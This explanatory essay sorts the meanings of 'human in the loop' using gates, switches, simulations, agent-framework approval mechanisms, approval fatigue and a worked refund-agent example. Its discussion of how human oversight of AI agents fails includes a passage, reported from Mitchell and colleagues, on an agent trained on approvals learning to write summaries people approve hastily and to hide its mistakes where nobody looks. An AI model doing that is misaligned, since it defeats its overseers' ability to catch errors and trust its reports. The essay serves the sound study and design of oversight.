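The simulator responds in under 20 milliseconds. Under the crossover model, this delay would reduce a driver's phase margin by less than 5 degrees at 4 radians per second.

In the first experiment, seven drivers tried a standard junction and one that replaces the left turn with a right turn followed by a U-turn. Jiang and colleagues measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it, and analysed gaps of less than five seconds. At 600 vehicles per hour in each lane, half of these gaps were 1.5 seconds or shorter at the new junction, compared with 18% at the standard one. At 800 vehicles per hour, the new junction looked safer, with 56% of these gaps at 2 seconds or less, compared with 76% at the standard one. Testing at a single traffic level could therefore have misled the agency, though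 the exact percentages are unreliable with only seven drivers.

The second experiment compared 70 trips driven by people with 70 driven by an energy-saving algorithm. The algorithm used 27.5% less energy on the approach to a traffic light. But it received the light's timing by radio, so the saving reflects that information as much as who was driving. Only seven people drove the 70 human trips, which makes those trips weaker evidence than trips by 70 different drivers.

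Some driving studies show only that a test is possible. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) simulates an automated car that reaches a stretch of motorway without lane markings and prompts the driver to take over. The simulator didn't move, so a driver couldn't feel the car swerve or brake. The paper describes the interaction between driver and system but does not evaluate it, so the study is not evidence that drivers take over in time.

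*Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed that includes both real hardware and real people, so "HITL" could correctly stand for either "hardware in the loop" or "human in the loop". Miniature cars drive around a 9-by-5-metre model road in traffic with cars that exist only in software. In one demonstration, four people and a set of algorithms controlled eight cars between them. The miniature cars introduce sensor errors and communication delays that software reproduces poorly, but they don't handle like full-sized cars.

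*Sky-Drive* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an even broader platform. People drive in its simulated traffic while cameras and other sensors record what they do, and human feedback also helps to train the driving algorithms. Huang and colleagues call both activities "human-in-the-loop" and plan to add hardware-in-the-loop tests. If a company developed a car on such a platform, readers couldn't tell from the phrase alone whether people had taught the algorithm, tested it or both.

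### Software agents and simulated customers

Developers testing a refund agent need a customer for it to talk to. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an AI model normally plays the customer. The model receives a goal, such as returning an order, and chats with the agent, which can look up and change records in an invented database. Software then checks whether the database ends up in the right state. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

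Everything in this test is simulated, even if the conversation sounds natural. It becomes a human-in-the-loop simulation if a real person plays the customer, or if a real clerk reviews the invented payments at an approval gate. A real customer helps to show whether the agent can serve customers, while a real clerk helps to show whether a clerk can catch the agent's mistakes.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with some.

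Differences in how GPT-4o and people wrote as customers may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real one might just ask for help with a return and wait for questions. People complained more bluntly when things went wrong.

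The automatic check often disagreed with customers' judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either verdict can be wrong, because some of the benchmark's tasks contain errors and a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

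*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the simulated customer could change an agent's success rate. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated customer could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

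They then chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those in which the agent always failed with a simulated customer to those in which it always succeeded, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The difference in averages is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth.

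Simulated customers were also a worse substitute for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss that its agent serves some people badly.

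Developers have tried to build more realistic simulated customers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes models trained on real people's side of conversations. Assistants look considerably worse when tested with these models than with the usual cooperative ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models are realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models built to imitate users or human behaviour, and none came close to matching people. Agents did worse with them than with real customers, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

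Instructing an ordinary model to behave more like the people in the study did not work either. In a small trial, the instructions brought some of the model's habits closer to theirs but lowered the overall match. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. This seems sensible, because simulated tests are cheap and repeatable, while tests with people show how far to trust the simulated results. The study's participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so a company would still need to check the results with customers like its own.

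Good simulated users are also difficult to tell from bad ones. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, on whether it follows its instructions. The simulated user's most common failure barely shows up in the agent's score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six. All three missed a user that favoured one agent over the others, and their combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work.

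The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but they designed those checks after seeing where the other checks fell short. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching the general behaviour of users and reproducing individual users. A simulated customer that accepts broken work is a serious problem for the refund company, because it would thank the agent for a refund that never arrived and the developers would record a success.

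Using real people avoids that error, but the result can still go out of date. Suppose ten clerks supervise the refund agent in a simulator and stop most of its wrong payments. That is evidence about those clerks working with that version of the agent, on that screen and at that pace. If the company updates the model or gives each clerk twice as many requests, it needs a new test. If it launches the agent without clerks, nobody will be there to stop a wrong payment.

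## People with authority over a running system

Once the refund agent is in service, a clerk can affect a particular payment only if the company has given them power over it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux classify such powers by what would happen without the person.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output when nobody outside it steps in, but they can prevent, change or override that output. "Decision" here means any output, including a prediction, a piece of text or an action such as a payment.

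One way to apply the definitions is to ask what happens to refunds when the clerk goes home early. The clerk was a gate if refunds pile up until morning, and had at most a switch if they keep going out.

A clerk who uses a switch to stop a £300 refund decides what happens to it just as much as a clerk who refuses it at a gate. The difference is in the refunds the clerk doesn't block. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds in a day and the clerk blocks three, the other 997 need the clerk's approval at a gate, but go out without it if the clerk only has a switch.

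### Approval or a chance to veto

Engineers often grade automation on a ten-level scale, best known from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The machine has more authority at each level. At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux point out that moving from level 5 to level 6 is just one more step on the scale, although the person's role changes in kind, from approving actions before they can happen to stopping actions that would otherwise go ahead.

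Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose 200 refund requests arrive in a day and the clerk has time to read 120. At level 5, the other 80 customers wait. At level 6, the agent pays all 80 when the veto period ends, including any that the clerk would have stopped. For refunds, delay is usually less harmful than letting mistakes through, but delaying a car's emergency brakes could be fatal.

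### The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has two firing modes, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) call the first mode "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop".

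Patriot had an automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight time of one Iraqi missile as three to four minutes. Patriot's developers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles. But Patriot operated in more crowded airspace than Safeguard, so it was more likely to misidentify an aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence it.

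During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F-18. After the first incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They improvised a gate by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready again.

The human check on firing failed after radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare and did not realise that the order would let the launchers fire. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

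The director was in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no missile could have left without that order, but nobody had decided to fire. A person's action can be necessary for an outcome without being a decision about it. The refund company could make the same mistake with a button marked "Continue" if the button sends the money but the clerk thinks it opens the next screen.

An operator could also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. The Air Force then insisted on authorising every Patriot launch itself, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the decision in essence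 took Patriot out of the fight.

Hawley also doubts that people can use a switch reliably after long uneventful periods. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even though US policy required "positive human control" and somebody sat at the console.

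### Before, during and after the action

Human intervention also has to come at the right time. Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system work and can step in immediately. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews what the system did, perhaps in daily logs, and corrects its future behaviour. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system acts.

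Only synchronous intervention can change an action that is under way. A clerk watching the payment queue can stop a wrong refund of £150 before it is sent. If the clerk finds it in the log on Friday, they can change the agent's instructions, but the money has already gone. A manager who capped refunds at £200 the week before has limited every refund the agent can make, but the cap doesn't stop this one because it is under £200.

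A review is synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long the delay. A clerk who goes through a batch of refunds at four o'clock is reviewing synchronously if the company holds them all until five.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows a real case of asynchronous review over three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, which had 159 student users. Their task was to comment on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a misleading explanation, the student had already read it, and the anonymised log did not show who the student was. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before relying on them, so the tutors' feedback was incorporated into the assistant only once. Tutors found the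 work repetitive and could not tell whether it made any difference. A better interface made the work less boring, but the tutors remained unsure whether it had any effect on the assistant.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops the third mode for agents. Its example is an assistant that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence every hour. Having the leader approve each reply would defeat the purpose of the assistant, but occasional checks of its overall behaviour would be too coarse to protect something like a colleague's unpublished results. The paper proposes that the leader write down rules, values and conditions for handing a decision back, then revise them after inspecting what the assistant did. A rule set in advance can therefore create a gate later, as it would if the refund company required a clerk's approval for any payment above £200.

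It seems a stretch to describe the person who sets such rules as "on the loop". Baum and Laux distinguish this mode from ordinary design because the rules apply to a particular deployment and the person can revise them in light of how the system behaves. The distinction is reasonable, but most people who hear that a human is on the loop will picture someone watching, and under this definition it could be a manager who set a spending cap months ago and has not checked the system since.

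### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a clerk who can stop payments watches every one and never intervenes. By the causal definition, the clerk has made no difference to any payment, and neither has a colleague who slept instead of watching. Baum and Laux accept this, but they don't think the watching was pointless, because the attentive clerk would have stopped a bad payment.

On a day without mistakes, however, the two clerks leave identical payment records, so the company can tell them apart only when there is a mistake to catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether the overseer catches them.

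If each payment needs the clerk's sign-off, the clerk is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. Another clerk could watch a similar screen just as attentively but would be on the loop if the software made payments without waiting for approval.

It can also be difficult to tell where one decision ends and the next begins. Baum and Laux imagine an automated car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for the driver to confirm or override the decision. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, this counts as anticipatory control. Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

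The refund agent has a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a clerk must approve every payment, but the agent can reject claims by itself. A company that worries mainly about losing money might not notice this gap, but a customer whose valid claim was rejected would. The agent may also have chosen the amount and the account before the clerk sees a payment request. The clerk controls those choices only if they can change them, rather than just approve or reject the whole request.

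These cases are consistent with the definitions, but to classify one, a speaker first has to specify which process, output and moment they mean.

### Oversight as a switch with added duties

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor an AI system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. An overseer therefore needs preparation and abilities as well as a switch. They argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such an overseer, whereas the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate.

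Baum and Laux reason that a process cannot run without its gate, so the person at the gate is part of the process, whereas an overseer stands outside it and judges it. A clerk who reads every request and refuses the bad ones reduces risk directly, but they would say that this clerk has two roles. The clerk acts as a gate by letting payments through and as an overseer by watching for signs that something is wrong. A clerk who stops paying attention still lets payments through but no longer provides oversight.

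This distinction seems useful, although in everyday usage approving something is a way of overseeing it. The definition doesn't specify how much risk reduction is "substantial", and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

Holding both roles is hard because the clerk has to keep the refunds moving and also notice when they should stop. If the company measures clerks by how many requests they clear, careful oversight counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues find a similar conflict among people who use agents for their own work, because these users want the result they are supposed to scrutinise. The researchers recommend choosing overseers who do not benefit from approving the output.

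Separating the roles isn't always practical, for example when a programmer works alone with a coding agent. Where the only plausible overseer is already the gate, Baum and Laux propose further layers of review. At the refund company, a supervisor with no queue to clear could look for patterns in the clerks' approvals, and someone else could check that the whole arrangement follows the rules. They also suggest designing the software to show when the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, for example by warning a clerk who approves a £300 refund for a £30 order. They accept that these measures would reduce the tension but not remove it.

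An overseer's judgment must also be partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an AI warning system for so long that it has changed their sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but may now miss the same cases it does. A refund clerk can end up in a similar position much sooner if the screen shows only the agent's own summary of the complaint.

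### How an agent waits for approval

LangGraph's documentation describes one way to build a gate into an agent. LangGraph is a framework for building agents from the company LangChain, and with it the refund company's approval step could work like this:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a refund of £300 on a certain order.
2. The software recognises that this tool needs approval and doesn't run the call.
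3. LangGraph saves the agent's state, which records how far it has got, and execution pauses.
4. The company's application shows the request to a clerk.
5. The clerk approves, edits or rejects it.
6. The application sends the answer back, and LangGraph loads the saved state and resumes execution.

Because the state is in a database, the clerk can answer in a minute or after the weekend. LangGraph waits indefinitely, so no refund goes out if nobody answers, which makes this a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

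Developers can also use a ready-made component, LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. If the clerk approves a call, the tool runs with the original arguments, here the order number and the amount. The clerk can also edit the call, for example by changing £300 to £30 or choosing a different tool. If they reject it, the model gets a written response in place of the tool's result. By default, the component groups all the calls from one model turn that need approval into a single request, so a clerk may have to decide on several payments at once.

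A developer can defeat the approval gate by putting code in the wrong place. After the clerk answers, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code emails the customer, the customer gets the email twice. If it sends the payment, the money goes out before the clerk has seen the request and may go out again afterwards.

The situation can also change while the agent waits. Suppose a customer requests a refund on Friday, the customer's bank reverses the charge on Saturday, and a clerk approves the refund on Monday. The customer gets the money twice, even though the approval was reasonable given what the clerk saw. LangGraph's documentation therefore advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before the agent acts.

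OpenAI's Agents SDK, another kit for building agents, works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of executing the call, then returns the pending request with a state from which the run can resume. The application approves or rejects the request and continues the same run.

OpenAI describes this as a way for "a person or policy" to approve an action. In its demonstration code, a support agent tries to cancel an order. The program prints a notice that approval is required, and its next line approves the request. Developers are supposed to replace that line with a real decision, but the agent would still run if they didn't. The program resumes when it receives an answer, and it cannot detect whether the answer came from a person or from code that approves every request.

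Other tools have this substitution built in. Strands Agents, a framework with a component called HumanInTheLoop, lets developers add a language model that classifies the risk of each call. According to Strands Agents, this classifier can decide whether to approve calls to tools that would otherwise need a person's approval. LangChain's documentation describes a simpler option, a rule in code that either sends a call to a person or approves it automatically. The refund company could use such a rule to pay refunds under £50 immediately. This may be sensible, but the clerk would then decide only on refunds of £50 or more.

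The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. This sentence was already in the November 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

An ability to deny is weaker than a gate, since a person with a stop button or ten seconds to veto a payment has that ability. The current text goes on to recommend confirmation prompts "to ensure a human is in the loop", which sounds more like a gate. It also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, so a clerk would see the actual amount and order number instead of relying on the agent's description.

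In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement. The protocol does not require any particular way for users to interact with tools. A developer can therefore leave out the prompts and still follow the standard, so a product that uses the protocol may not let anyone deny its tool calls.

### "Always allow" and the timer

Many products let people approve a tool once instead of at every call, because people soon tire of answering the same question. In OpenAI's SDK, an approval normally covers a single call, but the documentation describes an always_approve option that extends it to every later call of the same tool in that run. Strands Agents has a similar trust mode, in which a person who replies "trust" approves the current call and skips the prompts for that tool for the rest of the session.

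Suppose the agent asks to refund £12 and the clerk chooses "always allow". Later that day, the agent refunds £900 without asking, because the permission covers the tool used for both payments. The clerk was a gate for the first refund. They have a switch for the second if they are watching and can stop the payment. If they can only withdraw the permission for the future, their control is anticipatory. If they can't do that either, they have no authority left over the agent's refunds, though the screen may still describe the product as having a human in the loop.

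Developers can limit the damage in Strands by marking certain tools as impossible to trust in advance, so that they always prompt for approval. They could also split the refund tool into one for small payments and one for large payments, and let the permission cover only the tool for small payments.

Standing permissions are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had either used a mode that bypasses the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the tool that runs commands on their computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything.

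A timer can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. Before Google's coding agent Jules writes any code, it shows the user a plan and a button to approve it. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* adds that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, so there is "no need to babysit". The button looks like a gate to a user who stays on the page, but once the user leaves, it works like level 6 of the automation scale, which gives a person limited time to object.

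In January 2026, Google added a second agent that criticises and improves plans that do not require human intervention. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failures. A user who is asleep may well be better off with this check, but it gives no person a say over the plan.

A timer can also reject an action by default when no one responds. In an example from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an agent pauses before a risky action and cancels it if the approval request times out. Temporal makes software for long-running processes, and its agents can wait for days without using computing power. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI likewise advises developers to block the action if the review times out.

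However, refusing an agent's request can be less cautious than approving it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks for approval before the agent switches to a mode in which it plans first. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user complains about missing the chance to answer. Someone replies that the request expires after 15 seconds, and that the agent may then be told that the user rejected the switch. The agent planned less even though the user never clicked anything. Developers need to consider what the agent will do after a refusal as well as after an approval.

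### What an approval proves

A working gate proves only that someone acted, not that they read the request or judged it well. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to them. Each decision may require them to follow a long plan, understand the tools and foresee side effects, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it.

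Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe and an attentive user would have approved nearly all of them too.

A better test is to plant a mistake. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and saw a clearly dangerous command in one of the approval prompts partway through each session. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

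With this many testers, chance could explain an error of only about two percentage points, but there are two stronger reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also published the results while replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Even if real users caught three times as many such commands as the testers did, though, they would miss more than half.

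If the refund clerks did no better than the testers, a gate would stop about 14 of every 100 wrong payments. The other 86 would go out with a clerk's approval on record, so a later check would correctly find that a human had been in the loop.

Asking for approval less often may help. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing only for high-risk actions and giving reviewers enough context to decide. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since the users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They had evidently read the plans they rejected, though their reasons may have been unrelated to safety.

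## How to tell the meanings apart

A customer who hears that the refund company has a human in the loop can find out what that means by asking five questions about the person:

1. When do they act?
2. Do they act on data, a simulated case or a real action?
3. Could the output occur without them?
4. Can they stop this particular action?
5. What record would prove it?

Timing distinguishes raters and testers from the clerks who handle complaints as they arrive. What the person acts on also matters, because a tester may do exactly what a clerk does, on the same screen, but with invented money. Even at runtime, a person can only catch mistakes in what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so can't catch an error in the details of a later step. Similarly, a manager who approves a plan to refund everyone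 with a late delivery hasn't checked whether the agent pays one of them £90 or £900.

The third question separates a gate, which needs the person, from a switch, which doesn't. The answer to the fourth depends on whether the person has time to act as well as a button to press. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel could brake or take over at any moment. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before, and the driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. A driver watching the road might have braked without a warning, but one who waited for it had no time to prevent the collision.

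A useful record would look different if the claim were false. A screenshot of an approval button is poor evidence, because the agent might pay without waiting for anyone to click it. A log of a trial in which nobody answered and no money went out is much better evidence. It doesn't show that the clerks notice mistakes, so the company also needs to know how many they catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

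| Arrangement | When does the person act? | On what? | Could the output occur without them? | Can they stop this action? | What record would prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training feedback | Before or between deployments | Examples and model outputs | Yes | No | The labels or ratings, and the model version trained on them |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | During testing | Simulated cases | Yes | No, only a simulated one | A test report giving the participants, scenarios, software version and missed errors |
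| Gate | At runtime, before the action | A real action | No | Yes | Logs of requests and answers, and a trial in which nobody answered |
| Switch | At runtime, before the action takes full effect | A real action | Yes | Yes, if they notice in time | Logs of interventions, and a drill showing how long a stop takes |
| Fallback work | At runtime, after the software gives up | A real task | Not for tasks passed to them | Only in tasks passed to them | Logs of each handover and who finished the task |

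Some people don't fit neatly into any one row. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed could influence only later answers. Such feedback can change a system's behaviour without retraining the model, in which case it isn't strictly training feedback either.

### Five companies with one arrangement each

None of the five arrangements implies another. To see this, imagine five refund companies that each have exactly one:

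- Training feedback: raters help to train an agent, which the company tests only with automated checks and then leaves to run unwatched.
- Simulation: programmers write the refund rules by hand, so there is no model to train. Clerks try the software with invented customers, and the company launches it without them.
- Gate: similar software waits for a clerk to approve each payment, but nobody has tested whether clerks notice bad ones. Once a clerk approves a payment, nobody can recall it.
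- Switch: the software pays by itself while a supervisor watches the queue and can stop a payment.
- Fallback work: the software pays the claims it can read and sends illegible ones to a clerk, who settles them by hand and never sees the rest.

All five companies could truthfully say they have a human in the loop, but only two employ anyone who can stop a payment before the software makes it.

The fallback clerk does the software's job on illegible claims rather than judging the software's work. If the software misreads a claim with high confidence, the clerk never sees it. The role is still a little like a gate, because an illegible claim can't proceed until the clerk deals with it.

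### The refund agent in numbers

A company can also combine several arrangements, and they may then contribute very different amounts. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

The refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day. Training feedback cuts its wrong payments from 2% of requests to 1%, or from 200 a day to 100. The company then has 20 clerks review payments in a simulation with planted errors, and they catch 80% of the errors on average.

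Some clerks do much better than others, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the average is 15/√20, or about 3.4 points. Multiplying by 2.1, the usual factor for a 95% interval with 20 people, gives a margin of 7 points, so the interval runs from about 73% to 87%. The interval is for the average catch rate of similar clerks. If only one clerk is on duty, a rate of 65% or 95% would not be surprising.

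Finally, the company adds a gate for the 5% of requests with the largest sums. If errors are spread evenly and the clerks do as well as in the test, then

remaining errors = N·p·(1 − c·d) = 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 96 a day.

N is the number of requests, p is the error rate after training, c is the share of requests that reach the gate (the coverage), and d is the share of wrong payments that the clerks catch there. Only five of the 100 wrong payments reach the clerks, who stop four.

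So the raters prevent 100 wrong payments a day and the clerks prevent four, although only the clerks can stop a particular one. The simulation prevents none directly. It supplies the estimate of d, and here the uncertainty in that estimate hardly matters, because any catch rate from 73% to 87% leaves about 96 errors. Even perfect clerks would leave 95. To do much better, the company has to send more requests to the gate or improve the agent:

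| Requests that reach the gate | Errors left if clerks catch 14% | If they catch 80% | If they catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| 50% | 93 | 60 | 50 |
| 100% | 86 | 20 | 0 |

The 14% column is roughly how often Anthropic's paid testers stopped a dangerous command.

In the table, catch rate doesn't depend on coverage, which is optimistic. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. Suppose the company hires no extra clerks, and the clerks' catch rate falls by eight percentage points for every additional 10% of requests they review. When they review every request, they catch only 4% of errors and leave 96 a day uncaught, the same number as when they review 5% of requests. The best coverage would be about half, which leaves 78 errors a day uncaught.

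The clerks can also refuse correct payments, which the formula doesn't count. Of the 500 requests at the gate, 495 are correct. If the clerks refuse 4% of those, they turn away about 20 customers a day to stop four wrong payments.

The gate looks much better if the company measures money lost instead of counting errors. Say the large refunds average £600 and the others £40. Without the gate, wrong payments would cost £6,800 a day. The clerks save £2,400 of that, or 35%, even though they stop only 4% of the errors. If large requests attracted more fraud and made up 30 of the 100 wrong payments, the same clerks would stop 24 errors.

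### When one arrangement feeds another

The calculation uses a result from a simulation to predict how well a gate will work. This is a sensible use of human-in-the-loop simulation. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, say it has been neglected because testing has concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and not on how it fits with its operators.

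The prediction can fail if the test differs from the job. In a simulation, perhaps one payment in five is wrong, so that the researchers can collect enough data in an afternoon. At the refund company's gate, only one in a hundred would be wrong, and a clerk who has approved 80 correct payments in a row may be less alert when checking the next one.

Simulating an approver also doesn't require a person. In another set of slides, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber compare ways of getting a ground vehicle across a minefield. An AI model takes one minute to judge a stretch of path, while an expert takes 30. In one version, a human approver spends five minutes looking at the AI's confidence and passes doubtful stretches to the expert. The AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average and hit at least one mine in about 20% of runs. The AI with the approver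 and expert took 101.8 minutes and hit no mines.

However, the approver and the expert were part of the model, so this was not a human-in-the-loop simulation, even though it was about a human in the loop. They followed the rule every time and couldn't get bored or trust the AI too much. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents this kind of model as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. It also reports that some arrangements were sensitive to how much the humans and the AI trusted each other, which is a good reason to run those tests.

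Gates can also supply training data if the refund company keeps its clerks' answers. The answers cover only the largest 5% of requests, so the agent may learn little from them about small ones. They also include the clerks' mistakes. If clerks catch 14% of errors, they approve about four of the five wrong payments that reach them each day, and those four enter the training data as correct examples. Developers might not notice four bad examples among nearly 500 approvals.

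The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe could make this worse, because an agent trained on hasty approvals can learn to write summaries that people approve even more hastily.

Suppose this cuts the clerks' catch rate from 80% to 40% while the agent's error rate stays at 1%. The clerks now stop two wrong payments a day instead of four. If they never refuse a correct one, the approval rate rises from 99.2% to 99.6%, and a manager who judges the agent by that rate would conclude that it had improved.

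According to Mitchell and colleagues, the risk exists, even if nobody intends it, whenever developers optimise for approval and approval stops being a good sign that someone checked the work. They also worry that an agent could learn which failures people tend to notice and keep its mistakes where nobody looks. They present the loop as a possibility, supported by research on tired reviewers and on users' preference for flattering models, but don't measure it in a deployed agent.

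To detect it, they suggest planting known errors and checking whether clerks spend less time on each request while approving just as many, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance. Clerks may also learn to satisfy the checks without paying more attention. Planted errors seem the most useful check for training data, because the right answer is known in advance. The company could discard all approvals from any session in which the clerk missed a planted error.

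A simpler precaution is to check the feedback before using it, as the lecturer in Faas and colleagues' study did. But overseers may then doubt that their work matters, and Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can't remove that doubt if the corrections never reach the system.

### Rival vocabularies

Some early definitions of the phrase already covered several of these people. In 2017, Rahwan described the human in the loop as an operator who is a crucial part of an automated control process, but also used the phrase for workers who label data. Rahwan wrote that the human helps regulate AI by correcting the system when it misbehaves and by being accountable for the harm it does. Rahwan also counted programmers who spend years developing a driverless car, as part of "a much slower loop". They can be held accountable for a crash even though they can't take control of the car.

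Researchers have since proposed several ways to clarify the terminology. A fair test is to apply each one to the same four people at the refund company: a rater, a clerk who approves or refuses each large refund, a clerk who settles claims the agent couldn't read, and a manager who capped refunds last month.

Baum and Laux's causal definitions correctly place the approving clerk in the loop, because no large refund goes out without the clerk's approval. Baum and Laux restrict the definitions to runtime. Without that restriction, the definitions would also place the labeller in an active learning system in the loop, because training can't continue until somebody labels the next item. The definitions also don't distinguish the approving clerk from the fallback clerk, since each is necessary for the claims that reach them.

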